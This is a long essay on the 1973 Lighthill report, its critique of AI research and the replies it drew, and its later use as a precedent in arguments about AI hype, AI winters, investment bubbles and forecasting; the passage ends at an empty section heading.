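# The Lighthill report as a precedent in debates about AI hype and forecasting

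## What the Lighthill report said

The Lighthill report, formally titled "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey", is a 21-page survey of artificial intelligence (AI) research by the British applied mathematician James Lighthill. He wrote it in 1972, and Britain's Science Research Council published it in 1973. Lighthill found the field's results disappointing and doubted that it was a single field. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterwards. People still cite the report when they argue about whether AI deserves the excitement around it.

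### An outsider's commission

Lighthill was an applied mathematician who held the Lucasian chair at Cambridge. He was known for his work in fluid dynamics, where his 1952 paper founded aeroacoustics, the study of how moving air generates sound. He had never worked in AI. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the science done in British universities, was receiving more and more grant applications in AI. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an opinion from someone outside the field who understood mathematics, engineering and biology.

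Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out only to describe how the subject looked to a "lay person" after two months of reading and talking with researchers. He named some fifty people who had helped him, several of them leading figures in AI, and warned that the report was only a "highly personal view". Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found an expenses estimate in Lighthill's papers that roughly matches the two months, covering thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day. Agar also argues that the council steered the report beforehand, though it appeared independent.

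Lighthill deliberately left out a summary because he thought such a report could help only those who read all of it. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam, a former civil servant, judged that the report had its strongest effect on the great majority who had not read it.

The council printed the survey with comments from four other scientists. In *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) agree on much and disagree mostly about one of the three categories into which Lighthill divided the field.

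### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term motive. Category A, "advanced automation", covers work that aims to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters. Category C is the computer-based study of the central nervous system, and its goal is to understand brains and behaviour. A researcher in this category might model a network of nerve cells on a computer to test a hypothesis about the cerebellar cortex, a part of the brain involved in movement.

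Category B lay between the other two categories, and the B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any automatic device that mimics a range of human functions without trying to replace people at useful work. The category therefore included chess programs as well as machines that used a camera and a mechanical hand to stack coloured blocks on a table.

The report's whole argument depends on this middle category. Categories A and C each had a clear goal and closely related fields: control engineering and computer science for A, neurobiology and psychology for C. They shared some vocabulary, such as "pattern recognition" and "learning", but Lighthill thought this exaggerated the overlap, since a machine may recognise a pattern quite differently from a brain. If A and C were all there was, he reasoned, the council could fund them separately and universities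 could house them in separate departments. Only B could join them into one subject, and he took its main justification to be what it contributed to the other two. On that reasoning, AI's claim to be a coherent field depended on whether building robots had done much for automation or for the study of the brain.

### Twenty-five years of disappointment

Lighthill dated the field from Alan Turing's 1947 paper *Intelligent Machinery*, so he was assessing twenty-five years of work. Researchers had entered AI around 1950, and even around 1960, with high hopes. He wrote that by 1972 no part of the field had produced the "major impact that was then promised".

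Lighthill was less critical of categories A and C, which had respectable achievements, though smaller than their practitioners had hoped for. He thought that mix of success and disappointment was fairly typical of science. But he set a demanding standard for category A by comparing it with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same years. One British company had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system that performed better than human pilots, and the regulator had certified it only after being convinced that its failure rate was below one in ten million. AI's pattern-recognition programs could not yet compete with conventional methods.

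Lighthill was far more critical of Category B, the bridge, and concluded that it was not succeeding. Hand-eye machines needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with plainly different shapes. General-purpose problem solvers had interested psychologists but had always performed disappointingly on real problems.

Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, which is the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem or its store of knowledge grows. A program with *n* alternatives at each of *r* steps faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences. If it has 30 possible moves at each step and must look 6 steps ahead, there are 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, sequences. A machine that checks a million sequences a second would get through them in about twelve minutes, but looking ten steps ahead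 would take it nearly nineteen years.

Faster hardware does little to overcome the combinatorial explosion. When each step has thirty options, a computer thirty times as fast can search only one step further. Lighthill made this point about programs that prove mathematical theorems. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to run the general proof procedures of mathematical logic on a computer, but the explosion quickly cancelled out the gains from more powerful machines. Lighthill's own definition stressed a growing store of knowledge more than a lengthening chain of moves, but the number of combinations also grows exponentially in that case. A program can combine 20 facts into about a million different groups, and 40 facts into more than a trillion.

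### Knowledge that people had to supply

AI researchers did not dispute the arithmetic. They had known for years that blind search fails on large problems, and they had turned to heuristics, which are rules of thumb for where a program should look first. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of the four commentators, gave the example that to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, one should first go to London. The rule is not always right, but it saves the traveller from searching every road in Britain.

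Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked, but it troubled him that they came from human experts. The chess programs of 1972 played like experienced county club players, and chess masters beat them easily. They chose moves by scoring positions with a formula, and human experts had decided which features it should count and how heavily. The computer added speed and reliability, but "the intelligence contribution", Lighthill wrote, "is human". He made a similar point about Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a chemical compound from mass-spectrometer readings and listed the candidates in order of plausibility. He considered it excellent category A work and credited its success to a very careful study of how chemical structures relate to mass spectra. Across both categories, he found that programs were effective only when their designers had built in a great deal of human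 knowledge about one narrow domain.

This part of the report makes two claims, and the first is better supported. It is that exhaustive search cannot cope with large problems, which follows from the arithmetic. The second is that people must supply the knowledge needed to cut down the search, one narrow domain at a time. This fairly described the programs Lighthill had studied, but he extended it to programs nobody had written. Stuart Sutherland, the experimental psychologist who wrote the main reply, called this extension "almost an act of faith", since no one could yet know how much good heuristics would achieve in a system with a very large store of knowledge. He seems to have been right about the logic, but he also admitted that no solution was in sight to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics, so he had no working counterexample.

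### The Winograd postscript

The nearest thing to a counterexample was Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which described SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about blocks on a simulated table top. SHRDLU carried out commands to stack the blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about the blocks' current and earlier positions. Some researchers told Lighthill that they would have shared his pessimism until the thesis appeared, less than two years before he wrote. He thought the point serious enough to add a postscript about it.

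Lighthill called Winograd's work "a pleasure to read" and granted that Winograd had built a robot, in Lighthill's sense of the word, that was far more successful than the hand-eye machines, but this did not change his view of the field. Winograd considered full use of stored knowledge about the table top essential to the program's success, which matched what Lighthill had found everywhere else. A large computer and very sophisticated programming were just enough for a slow conversation about a handful of blocks. The tiny setting also let the program resolve ambiguous sentences by formal proof, but Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat the same methods in a much wider world. He concluded that the thesis mattered mainly for what it suggested about human language, so he counted its chief contribution under category C.

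That last step is the weakest, because if a success in category B can count as a success for category C whenever it teaches psychologists something, B will look unproductive whatever its researchers do. Sutherland complained that Lighthill had drawn the boundary so vaguely, and named so few people on either side of it, that he might be crediting C with B's achievements. He also denied that Winograd's program was a lone success, since it drew on ten years of earlier category B research, including PLANNER, a programming language developed mainly by Carl Hewitt. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because a program that can talk only about blocks gives little evidence about how programs would handle other subjects.

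### A forecast without a budget

Lighthill therefore predicted that AI would split up over the next twenty-five years. Category A would merge into the industries that used it, category C would merge into psychology and neurobiology, and category B would lose prestige and eventually funding. He also made narrower forecasts, including some about translation and speech recognition.

The published report is an argument about the state of artificial intelligence research worldwide. It contains no costed recommendations, as Lighthill himself noted, and he left detailed decisions to the council's boards and committees. He also stated that the public version omitted all his specific comments on British research, so the text that later writers quote lacks the parts closest to a funding decision.

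### Sutherland's reply

Sutherland, who taught at the University of Sussex, kept the letter B but took it to stand for "basic research". He wrote that its aim was to investigate the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour and to find the general principles behind them, whether or not any animal used those mechanisms and whether or not they were the cheapest way to do a job. If category B has a scientific aim of its own, it no longer has to be justified by what it contributes to A and C, and Lighthill's test for it loses most of its force.

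Sutherland thought that neither category A nor category C could take over the task. Engineers in category A must look for the most economical solution, which often needs no intelligence, as when an aircraft lands by following a beam. Researchers in category C must reproduce the brain's peculiarities, such as a short-term memory that holds only about seven items. Sutherland also defended research on robots, arguing that people who prepare the input for a program do much of the hard work of perception without noticing. Researchers realised how messy most visual input is only when they gave machines raw images of real, three-dimensional scenes.

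Sutherland also argued that category B passed even Lighthill's test, because most of the useful ideas had spread from it to other areas. His examples included list-processing languages, which spare programmers from working out storage space in advance, and backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier point and tries another route. Needham, who basically agreed with Lighthill, rejected this argument. He called backtracking a technique "of much antiquity". He had also met one of AI's supposedly recent insights, that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, sixteen years earlier. His objection weakens the argument from spin-offs but does not affect the claim about basic research. On that claim, Needham doubted that there were many general principles to find, though he conceded that researchers had already found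 at least one. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an Edinburgh scientist who also sided with Lighthill on most points, had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of category B.

Sutherland had a stake in the outcome. His university, Sussex, was one of the two main British centres for AI, and Bushell recounts that both were pressing for money to buy expensive American computers. Yet he harshly criticised the research he wanted the council to support. He wrote that Britain had little first-class basic work in AI, that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending £1 million on it straight away would not be profitable. He proposed sending young researchers to train in the United States and buying a machine that could run American programs when they came back. Lighthill and Sutherland therefore agreed more about the state of British AI than about whether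 its central questions were worth asking.

### Later terms and later uses

Present-day discussions of the report use two terms that Lighthill did not. An *AI winter* is a period of reduced funding for AI research and reduced interest in it. The phrase dates from a 1984 panel discussion, eleven years after the report came out. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. What people mean by a "short" or "long" timeline has changed. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* notes that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant something like ten to twenty years, whereas many people with supposedly long timelines now expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years.

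People in these debates cite the Lighthill report mainly as a warning against overpromising, an example of mistaken pessimism, or evidence in research on how past AI forecasts turned out.

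## The report as a warning against overpromising

Many writers cite the Lighthill report as a cautionary tale about hype. They argue that AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised far more than they could deliver, and that their failure to deliver led to the report, which caused funding to collapse. They say researchers and companies are making the same sort of promises today and should tone down their claims or expect another AI winter.

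### Who makes the argument

Some writers use the report mainly as history. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) describes AI as alternating between springs and winters, and says the Lighthill report and a similar American study led to sharp funding cuts in both countries. She thinks experts overpromise because they misunderstand intelligence, and she doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. For example, they treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. If she is right, researchers will go on overpromising even when they try to be careful. *A Brief History of AI*, by Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022), puts more of the blame on media excitement and exaggeration by experts.

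Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, uses this history to advise language researchers who talk to journalists. Wilson follows the computer scientist James Hendler, who traced the AI winter of the 1980s to three conditions. American government funding had fallen in the 1970s, though the effect took five to ten years to appear because approved projects continued until they ended. AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, even though industry was using them successfully. And cheap hardware had upset the balance of power in research. Hendler explains the American funding cuts by quoting Lighthill's sentence about the "major impact" that researchers had promised, which is a stretch because Lighthill was advising a British council.

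Wilson's advice does not depend on this history. Wilson argues that modest expectations do a field little harm compared with a sudden collapse of interest, so researchers should tell the public about language technology that already works without attracting much notice, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books. Wilson concedes that one careful researcher will hardly change public opinion.

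Others mention Lighthill more briefly. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, uses the report to mark the start of the first AI winter, but he bases his warning that researchers "should be careful about our claims" on the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, cites Lighthill to support the claim that AI had no usable breakthroughs in the 1960s and 1970s. But Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, so it cannot cover the rest of the 1970s, and he praised the chemistry program DENDRAL.

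### What researchers had promised

Lighthill had overpromising in mind. He wrote that "able and respected scientists" had told him in letters that the 1980s might bring an "all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base", and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name the scientists. He thought anyone reading such predictions in 1972 would be wise to check how earlier ones had turned out.

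Lighthill also wrote that the publicised claims went further than most researchers in the field had expected, and that their failure embarrassed those researchers. The cautionary tale usually leaves this out. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, reported in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), suggests that opinion was divided. In it, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders and a critic of the report, admitted that some AI researchers had overclaimed.

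Writers usually illustrate this optimism with two quotations. One comes from Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Mitchell quotes the line without its context, which Muehlhauser supplies. Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. He expected people to keep jobs in rough, changeable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some jobs that require meeting customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level machine intelligence.

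The context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. It only rebuts the idea that he foresaw people with no work left to do. He still made an extravagant forecast about what machines would be able to do, and it failed. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, provided that the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. But Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically", so he was describing machines' capabilities first and the division of work between people and machines second. Thomas Haigh (2023), in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, quotes another forecast that Simon made in 1960, that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organisations.

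The other quotation is much less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the reporter, Brad Darrach. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and imagined it exploring the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, recalled that the researchers never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky may still have said something of the kind, but the quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence. He did write in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be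 "substantially solved", and that quotation can be used instead.

The deadlines are another problem for the argument, because the most famous ones had not passed by 1973. Simon's twenty years ran until 1980, Minsky's generation ran into the 1990s, and Lighthill's correspondents were writing about the 1980s and 2000. Other promises had already failed. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but fifteen years later the best programs still played like county club players. So Lighthill had real failures to point to, but the most famous promises could have hurt the field in 1973 only by sounding implausible.

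### What the report attacked

The published text of Lighthill's report does not call for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain, although Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history of AI that Lighthill had called for one. Lighthill expected parts of categories A and C to make "very substantial further progress". He predicted that category B would lose its funding, but he did not ask anyone to remove it. He knew that a prediction addressed to the funder can work like a recommendation, and remarked that the council's decisions could strongly influence the British part of the future he was describing. The published text lacks his comments on British research, so it cannot establish everything he advised.

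Lighthill's main targets were robots and general-purpose problem solvers, and the 1966 ALPAC report in the United States reviewed machine translation. Toosi and colleagues wrongly state that both reports dealt mostly with artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected nerve cells. Lighthill discussed neural networks under category C, where he saw potential value in studying the types that might recall associations or classify things. His only warning to theorists was not to neglect the biological facts.

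The famous criticism of neural networks came from Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 book *Perceptrons* set out the limits of single-layer networks. Such a network cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. The mix-up matters because neural networks are the basis of today's AI, and a reader of Toosi and colleagues could easily conclude that Lighthill had condemned them.

### Why the council wanted a report

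Archival evidence complicates the idea that broken promises produced the report. Agar traces Lighthill's verdict on category B to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had delayed his 1952 paper on aeroacoustics for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. Thirty years later he was still complaining about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry. Given these views, he might well have been unenthusiastic about category B even if its researchers had promised nothing.

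The council had its own suspicions, and Agar quotes a letter in which its chairman, Flowers, wrote of "plausible charlatans". Haigh goes further and states that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important centre for AI research in Britain. Some later correspondence fits this claim, such as Lighthill's 1982 remark that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But Lighthill's satisfaction with the result ten years later does not prove that anyone planned it. Agar finds, more cautiously, that the council gave the report a preliminary steer.

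Hype probably contributed to the hostility. Agar quotes James Fleck, who studied how AI became established as a discipline, on the "surfeit of publicity" that AI attracted. Fleck also mentioned that other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, resented the AI researchers for teaching little. Overpromising was therefore one of several causes, and some of the others were specific to one university.

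### What happened to the money

The usual story is that funding then collapsed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, still describes an AI winter in which funding "all but dried up".

Haigh looked for signs of this winter in the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the US-based Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also growing as a share of computing. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to the group.

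These numbers count interested people, not grants, so they cannot show that British laboratories kept their funding. Agar still holds that the report stalled AI research in Britain, and Haigh's figures don't contradict that. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse. American researchers faced a separate funding problem. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the defence research agency ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Haigh suspects that people at such elite laboratories felt the change most, and that they later wrote the memoirs. But insiders' memories differ, and Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, dated the field's "boomtimes" from about 1975.

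The 1966 ALPAC report is a clearer example than the Lighthill report of criticism that led to researchers losing their funding. The committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the American government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

It is also unclear how much modesty would have helped. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, argue that the leading methods of each period had run into mathematical limits. They distinguish limits on what a system can represent, how much computation it needs, and how much data it needs to learn reliably, and call a method fragile when at least two apply at once. The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill stressed is a limit on computation. The paper does not claim that theorems caused the winters. But if it is right about the limits, more modest claims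 would have spared researchers some embarrassment without making their programs work any better, and a sceptical funder might still have cut their grants.

British funding later recovered, partly because of another bold promise. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which paid for research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" alongside other computing. This recovery complicates the warning against overpromising. Haigh points out that early AI depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close, so a laboratory that promised less might have received less money.

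### One council then, many investors now

Today's promises are at least as large as those of the 1960s. Wilson's examples, from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, include radical improvements in biology and human welfare, and even global peace. Whether a disappointment would have the same effect as in 1973 depends on who pays for AI and why.

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so exposed to the whims of government agencies: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had little to sell. The first two still hold, since a few companies build the leading models and the computers cost far more than before. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures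 reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

The third reason no longer applies, because AI now has customers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence than OpenAI's user count, since much of the money comes from the same building boom whose wisdom is in question. Mitchell lists speech recognition and machine translation, which Lighthill counted among the field's failures, as things that neural networks already do.

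No research council could now halt AI by following one adviser's recommendation, but investors can still lose confidence together, and worry about that was common well before share prices fell. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) links a surge of stories about this worry to disappointment with a new version of ChatGPT and to an MIT study in which 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI investment. Fortune (2025) described corporate projects stuck in "pilot purgatory" and asked whether an AI winter would follow.

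### Hype cycles

People who expect an AI winter often appeal to the *hype cycle*, a model that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. The model adds together two curves. The first tracks expectations of a new technology, which shoot up and then fall. The second tracks the technology itself, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The combined curve has a peak of inflated expectations, a "trough of disillusionment", and a gradual climb to steady, productive use. Senator placed generative AI just short of the peak.

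Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, object that AI is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own cycle. Neural networks went through several cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s. They conclude that inflated expectations in the past prove nothing about the future.

They also combined sixteen published illustrations of AI's summers and winters, including one from Toosi and colleagues, by scoring each drawing's highest point as +10 and its lowest as −10. The illustrations show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, but none mentions that period's boom in research on the Semantic Web, an attempt to make web pages intelligible to machines. Such a chart records what people remember about a period. Haigh's membership figures raise the same doubt about the winter of the 1970s.

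### A bubble and a winter

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 helps distinguish two things that the word "winter" conflates. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). Later that month Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, used 170 years of financial journalism to estimate a 97% likelihood of an AI financial bubble.

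In a financial bubble, investors pay more for shares than the companies' future profits will justify, which can happen even when the technology works. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Lighthill's complaints were about what the programs themselves could not do, which share prices do not measure.

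Senator's own examples show that hype does not always end in disillusionment, and that a useful technology can still disappoint. He distinguishes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, a gradual settling into realistic use, and "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He puts the internet in the last group despite its "growing pains" after the hype of the late 1990s, and thinks AI based on language models could join it. Expert systems ended in disillusionment, although some had been useful. One that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

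A crash could still hurt research. Policy@Manchester (2025) warned that a massive loss of confidence in AI could spread to robotics and reduce government support and research funding for the field. Roboticists might then lose their grants because investors had overpaid for data centres, regardless of what the roboticists had promised.

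## The report as an example of mistaken pessimism

Lighthill's critics draw the opposite lesson from his report, arguing that people should distrust confident scepticism about AI, especially from outsiders. Lighthill was an eminent scientist with no experience of AI, and he spent two months on the subject before deciding that its central project was failing. Machines have since learned to do much of what he thought they could not.

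The fullest versions of this argument date from the 1970s and 1990 and come from researchers whose field Lighthill had criticised. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has since made the argument much more persuasive, but recent versions are hard to find. One recent work, *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), connects the report with the debate over whether today's AI is a technological leap or a financial bubble.

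### McCarthy's review

In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether or not a brain does it the same way. He thought such a study was possible because methods depend more on the problem than on the solver. For example, he wrote that chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors".

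This is close to Sutherland's defence of basic research, but McCarthy also used it to show that one of Lighthill's comparisons was unfair. The automatic landing system that Lighthill admired relied on radio signals to fix the aircraft's position and on a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road, and avoid cows and potholes. McCarthy argued that this would take AI, though he conceded that AI was not nearly ready for the still harder problem of driving a car in an uncontrolled environment.

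McCarthy also identified a technical mistake of Lighthill's. Lighthill had written that a chess program's skill came from the formula that scored positions. Experiments had shown that programs usually lost because they had not examined the right line of play, and seldom because they had misjudged the position at the end of it. In his notes on the report, McCarthy (1973) called this "Lighthill's goof on chess", but admitted that others had made the same mistake until experiments convinced them otherwise.

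McCarthy concluded that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but added that this did not prove that everything in AI was all right. Much of the field had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do a new thing and writes a paper announcing it, with no coherent account of how the program works. Inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published wrong predictions of what computers would achieve and when. Nobody had written a comprehensive review of AI, most likely because the field was confused about what its achievements were. He rated AI "only moderately successful", with progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical ones.

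McCarthy and Lighthill therefore disagreed less about AI's record than about how long a science can go without results before people should give up on it. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London, where he pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC left the exchange out of its broadcast, so the story rests on McCarthy's memory. If it is accurate, Lighthill gave up on hard problems rather easily, since his colleagues kept studying turbulence and, by McCarthy's account, made considerable advances. In 1990 McCarthy estimated that AI might need between 5 and 500 years to match people in every domain, a candid range but one too wide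 to be much help to a research council deciding what to fund.

### Forecasts with a deadline

Whether Lighthill was wrong depends on the claim. Some of his claims were forecasts with dates, which anyone can check once the date has passed. Others were judgements, with no date attached, that something was out of reach or unpromising.

In his most important forecast with a specific date, Lighthill wrote that it was unrealistic to expect anyone in the 20th century to develop a highly general system that could learn or organise itself while handling a large store of knowledge. He presented this as the usual conclusion of people who had studied the research, and contrasted it with the "awe-inspiring" future that some scientists had described to him. He was right, as expert systems worked only in narrow fields and the century ended without anything like the general system he had in mind.

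Today's language models cannot change that result, because a forecast that something will not happen by 2000 is not wrong if it happens later.

The deadline does reveal a different weakness. Lighthill considered any speculation beyond the end of the century too uncertain to mention or to base research decisions on. A funder who follows that rule will turn down every project that needs thirty years, however valuable it might prove. Galanos and Hinton (2024) discuss one such project in an interview. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, arrived at Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, the year Lighthill wrote his report. His supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, kept trying to persuade him that neural networks were the wrong approach, and Hinton kept asking for another six months. He now says it was lucky that he did not tell Longuet-Higgins it would take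 fifty years.

Hinton's story is a poor argument for trusting insiders, though, because the people who told him to stop were AI researchers. They believed that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be nonsense, and they admired Winograd's thesis. Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, blamed the choice of an outsider. By his account, the council's own computing committee had drafted a review that earmarked machine intelligence for more support, and Flowers had read it before he personally asked Lighthill for another opinion. Michie contrasted this with the American ALPAC committee, whose chairman knew the technical field well. But ALPAC was about as gloomy as Lighthill on machine translation, so knowing a field does not prevent pessimism about it.

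Lighthill's forecast about teaching also held up. He wrote that the 1970s were "not the right decade" to begin research on programs that would use natural language to teach any large body of knowledge. He meant programs that could compose new material for a pupil, whereas existing ones printed stored facts and multiple-choice questions. Lam found in 1990 that this had still not been achieved, although AI had helped somewhat with working out what a particular learner had trouble with. Teaching programs still depended mainly on prepared material in 1997. Chatbots now write explanations and exercises on request, but they arrived about fifty years after Lighthill's advice. One could object that he was advising on when to start, and that work begun in the 1970s might have produced results later, but those results would have taken a long time to arrive.

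Lighthill's forecast that the field would split up by 1997 was less accurate. In that year AI still had its own journals, conferences and university departments. Researchers in vision, speech and robotics had formed communities with their own meetings, which fits his expectation of specialisation, but they had not divided into automation and brain science. Michie judged in 1990 that the forecast was "not borne out by subsequent history", and pointed to the many new centres that mixed computing with psychology and brain research. Michie had a grievance, since he had lost his robot project at Edinburgh in February 1973. He recalled that Lighthill had asked to see the robot in 1972 but had not wanted anyone to operate or explain it.

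In Britain the report may have helped to fulfil its own forecast. According to Michie, the officials behind the Alvey programme were so wary of the discredited "bridge" that they avoided the term "artificial intelligence", and machine learning research did not fit easily into what they would support. Lam thought that AI research was too widespread for Lighthill's verdict to have been self-fulfilling. Michie answered that Britain had accounted for a substantial share of the world's best work in 1973, and that many of its most gifted researchers then left. This dispute matters more for judging the report's effects than for judging its forecast, which was about the whole world and failed despite any such effect in Britain.

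Neural networks, which Lighthill had placed in category C, fit his argument especially poorly. Lam observed that by the late 1980s computer scientists had taken them up for practical pattern matching, so an idea from the study of the brain was being used in automation, the kind of transfer category B was supposed to make possible. McCarthy would have disputed this description, because he held that the learning methods rested on mathematics and owed nothing to observations of nerve cells. But if he was right, the methods belonged to the general study of intelligence that Lighthill had left out.

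The categories also exclude some of the evidence against the forecast. Jackson complained in *Reply to Lam* that once Lam and Lighthill had put expert systems in category A, nobody could use the success of those systems to defend mainstream AI, even though their rules had very mixed origins.

### Judgements without a deadline

Undated judgements are harder to score fairly than dated forecasts. One success can refute the claim that a task is out of reach, but nothing can confirm it, because someone might manage the task next year. Lighthill's undated judgements were therefore bound to look worse over time than his dated forecasts. Later successes still count against them, especially those that came soon after the report. Lighthill could have replied that he was describing only 1972, but he was writing for people who had to decide which research to support, and his judgements were useful to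 them only if they implied something about the future.

Lighthill wrote that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". In 1990, Lam thought this was still mostly true, except for signature checking and some Japanese systems that read clearly written characters. Eight years later, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a system based on neural networks that was reading several million bank cheques a day. Phones can now turn handwritten notes into text.

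Lighthill thought a machine could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. In 1990 Lam knew of no product for continuous speech, though companies were showing visitors prototypes said to handle 2,000 words. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling dictation software that handled continuous speech and tens of thousands of words. In 2009 two of Hinton's students showed that neural networks were slightly better than established methods at the first stage of recognition, which deals with the sounds themselves. As Galanos and Hinton recount, Google had built this approach into Android phones by 2012, and neural networks eventually took over the whole task.

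Lighthill's judgement on translation was the first to prove wrong. He argued that a program had to store very detailed knowledge of the subject under discussion to handle language, and that this "augur[ed] badly" for commercially valuable translation. By 1990 the European Commission was using a program called Systran on official documents, and Japanese companies were buying similar systems. The results needed editing. Systran once translated "satellite channel" for Lam as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel. Lam also thought that these systems owed little to AI, because they relied on ever larger dictionaries and conventional computing. Still, Lighthill had doubted that useful translation programs would be available, and they were. The search engine AltaVista offered Systran's translations free on the web in late 1997, and neural networks have since taken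 over this task as well.

Lighthill's judgements on handwriting, speech and translation had all begun to prove wrong within the 25 years he was willing to discuss. His refusal to look beyond 2000 is a good defence of his forecast about general learning systems, but not of these judgements.

### Theorem proving and the Riemann hypothesis

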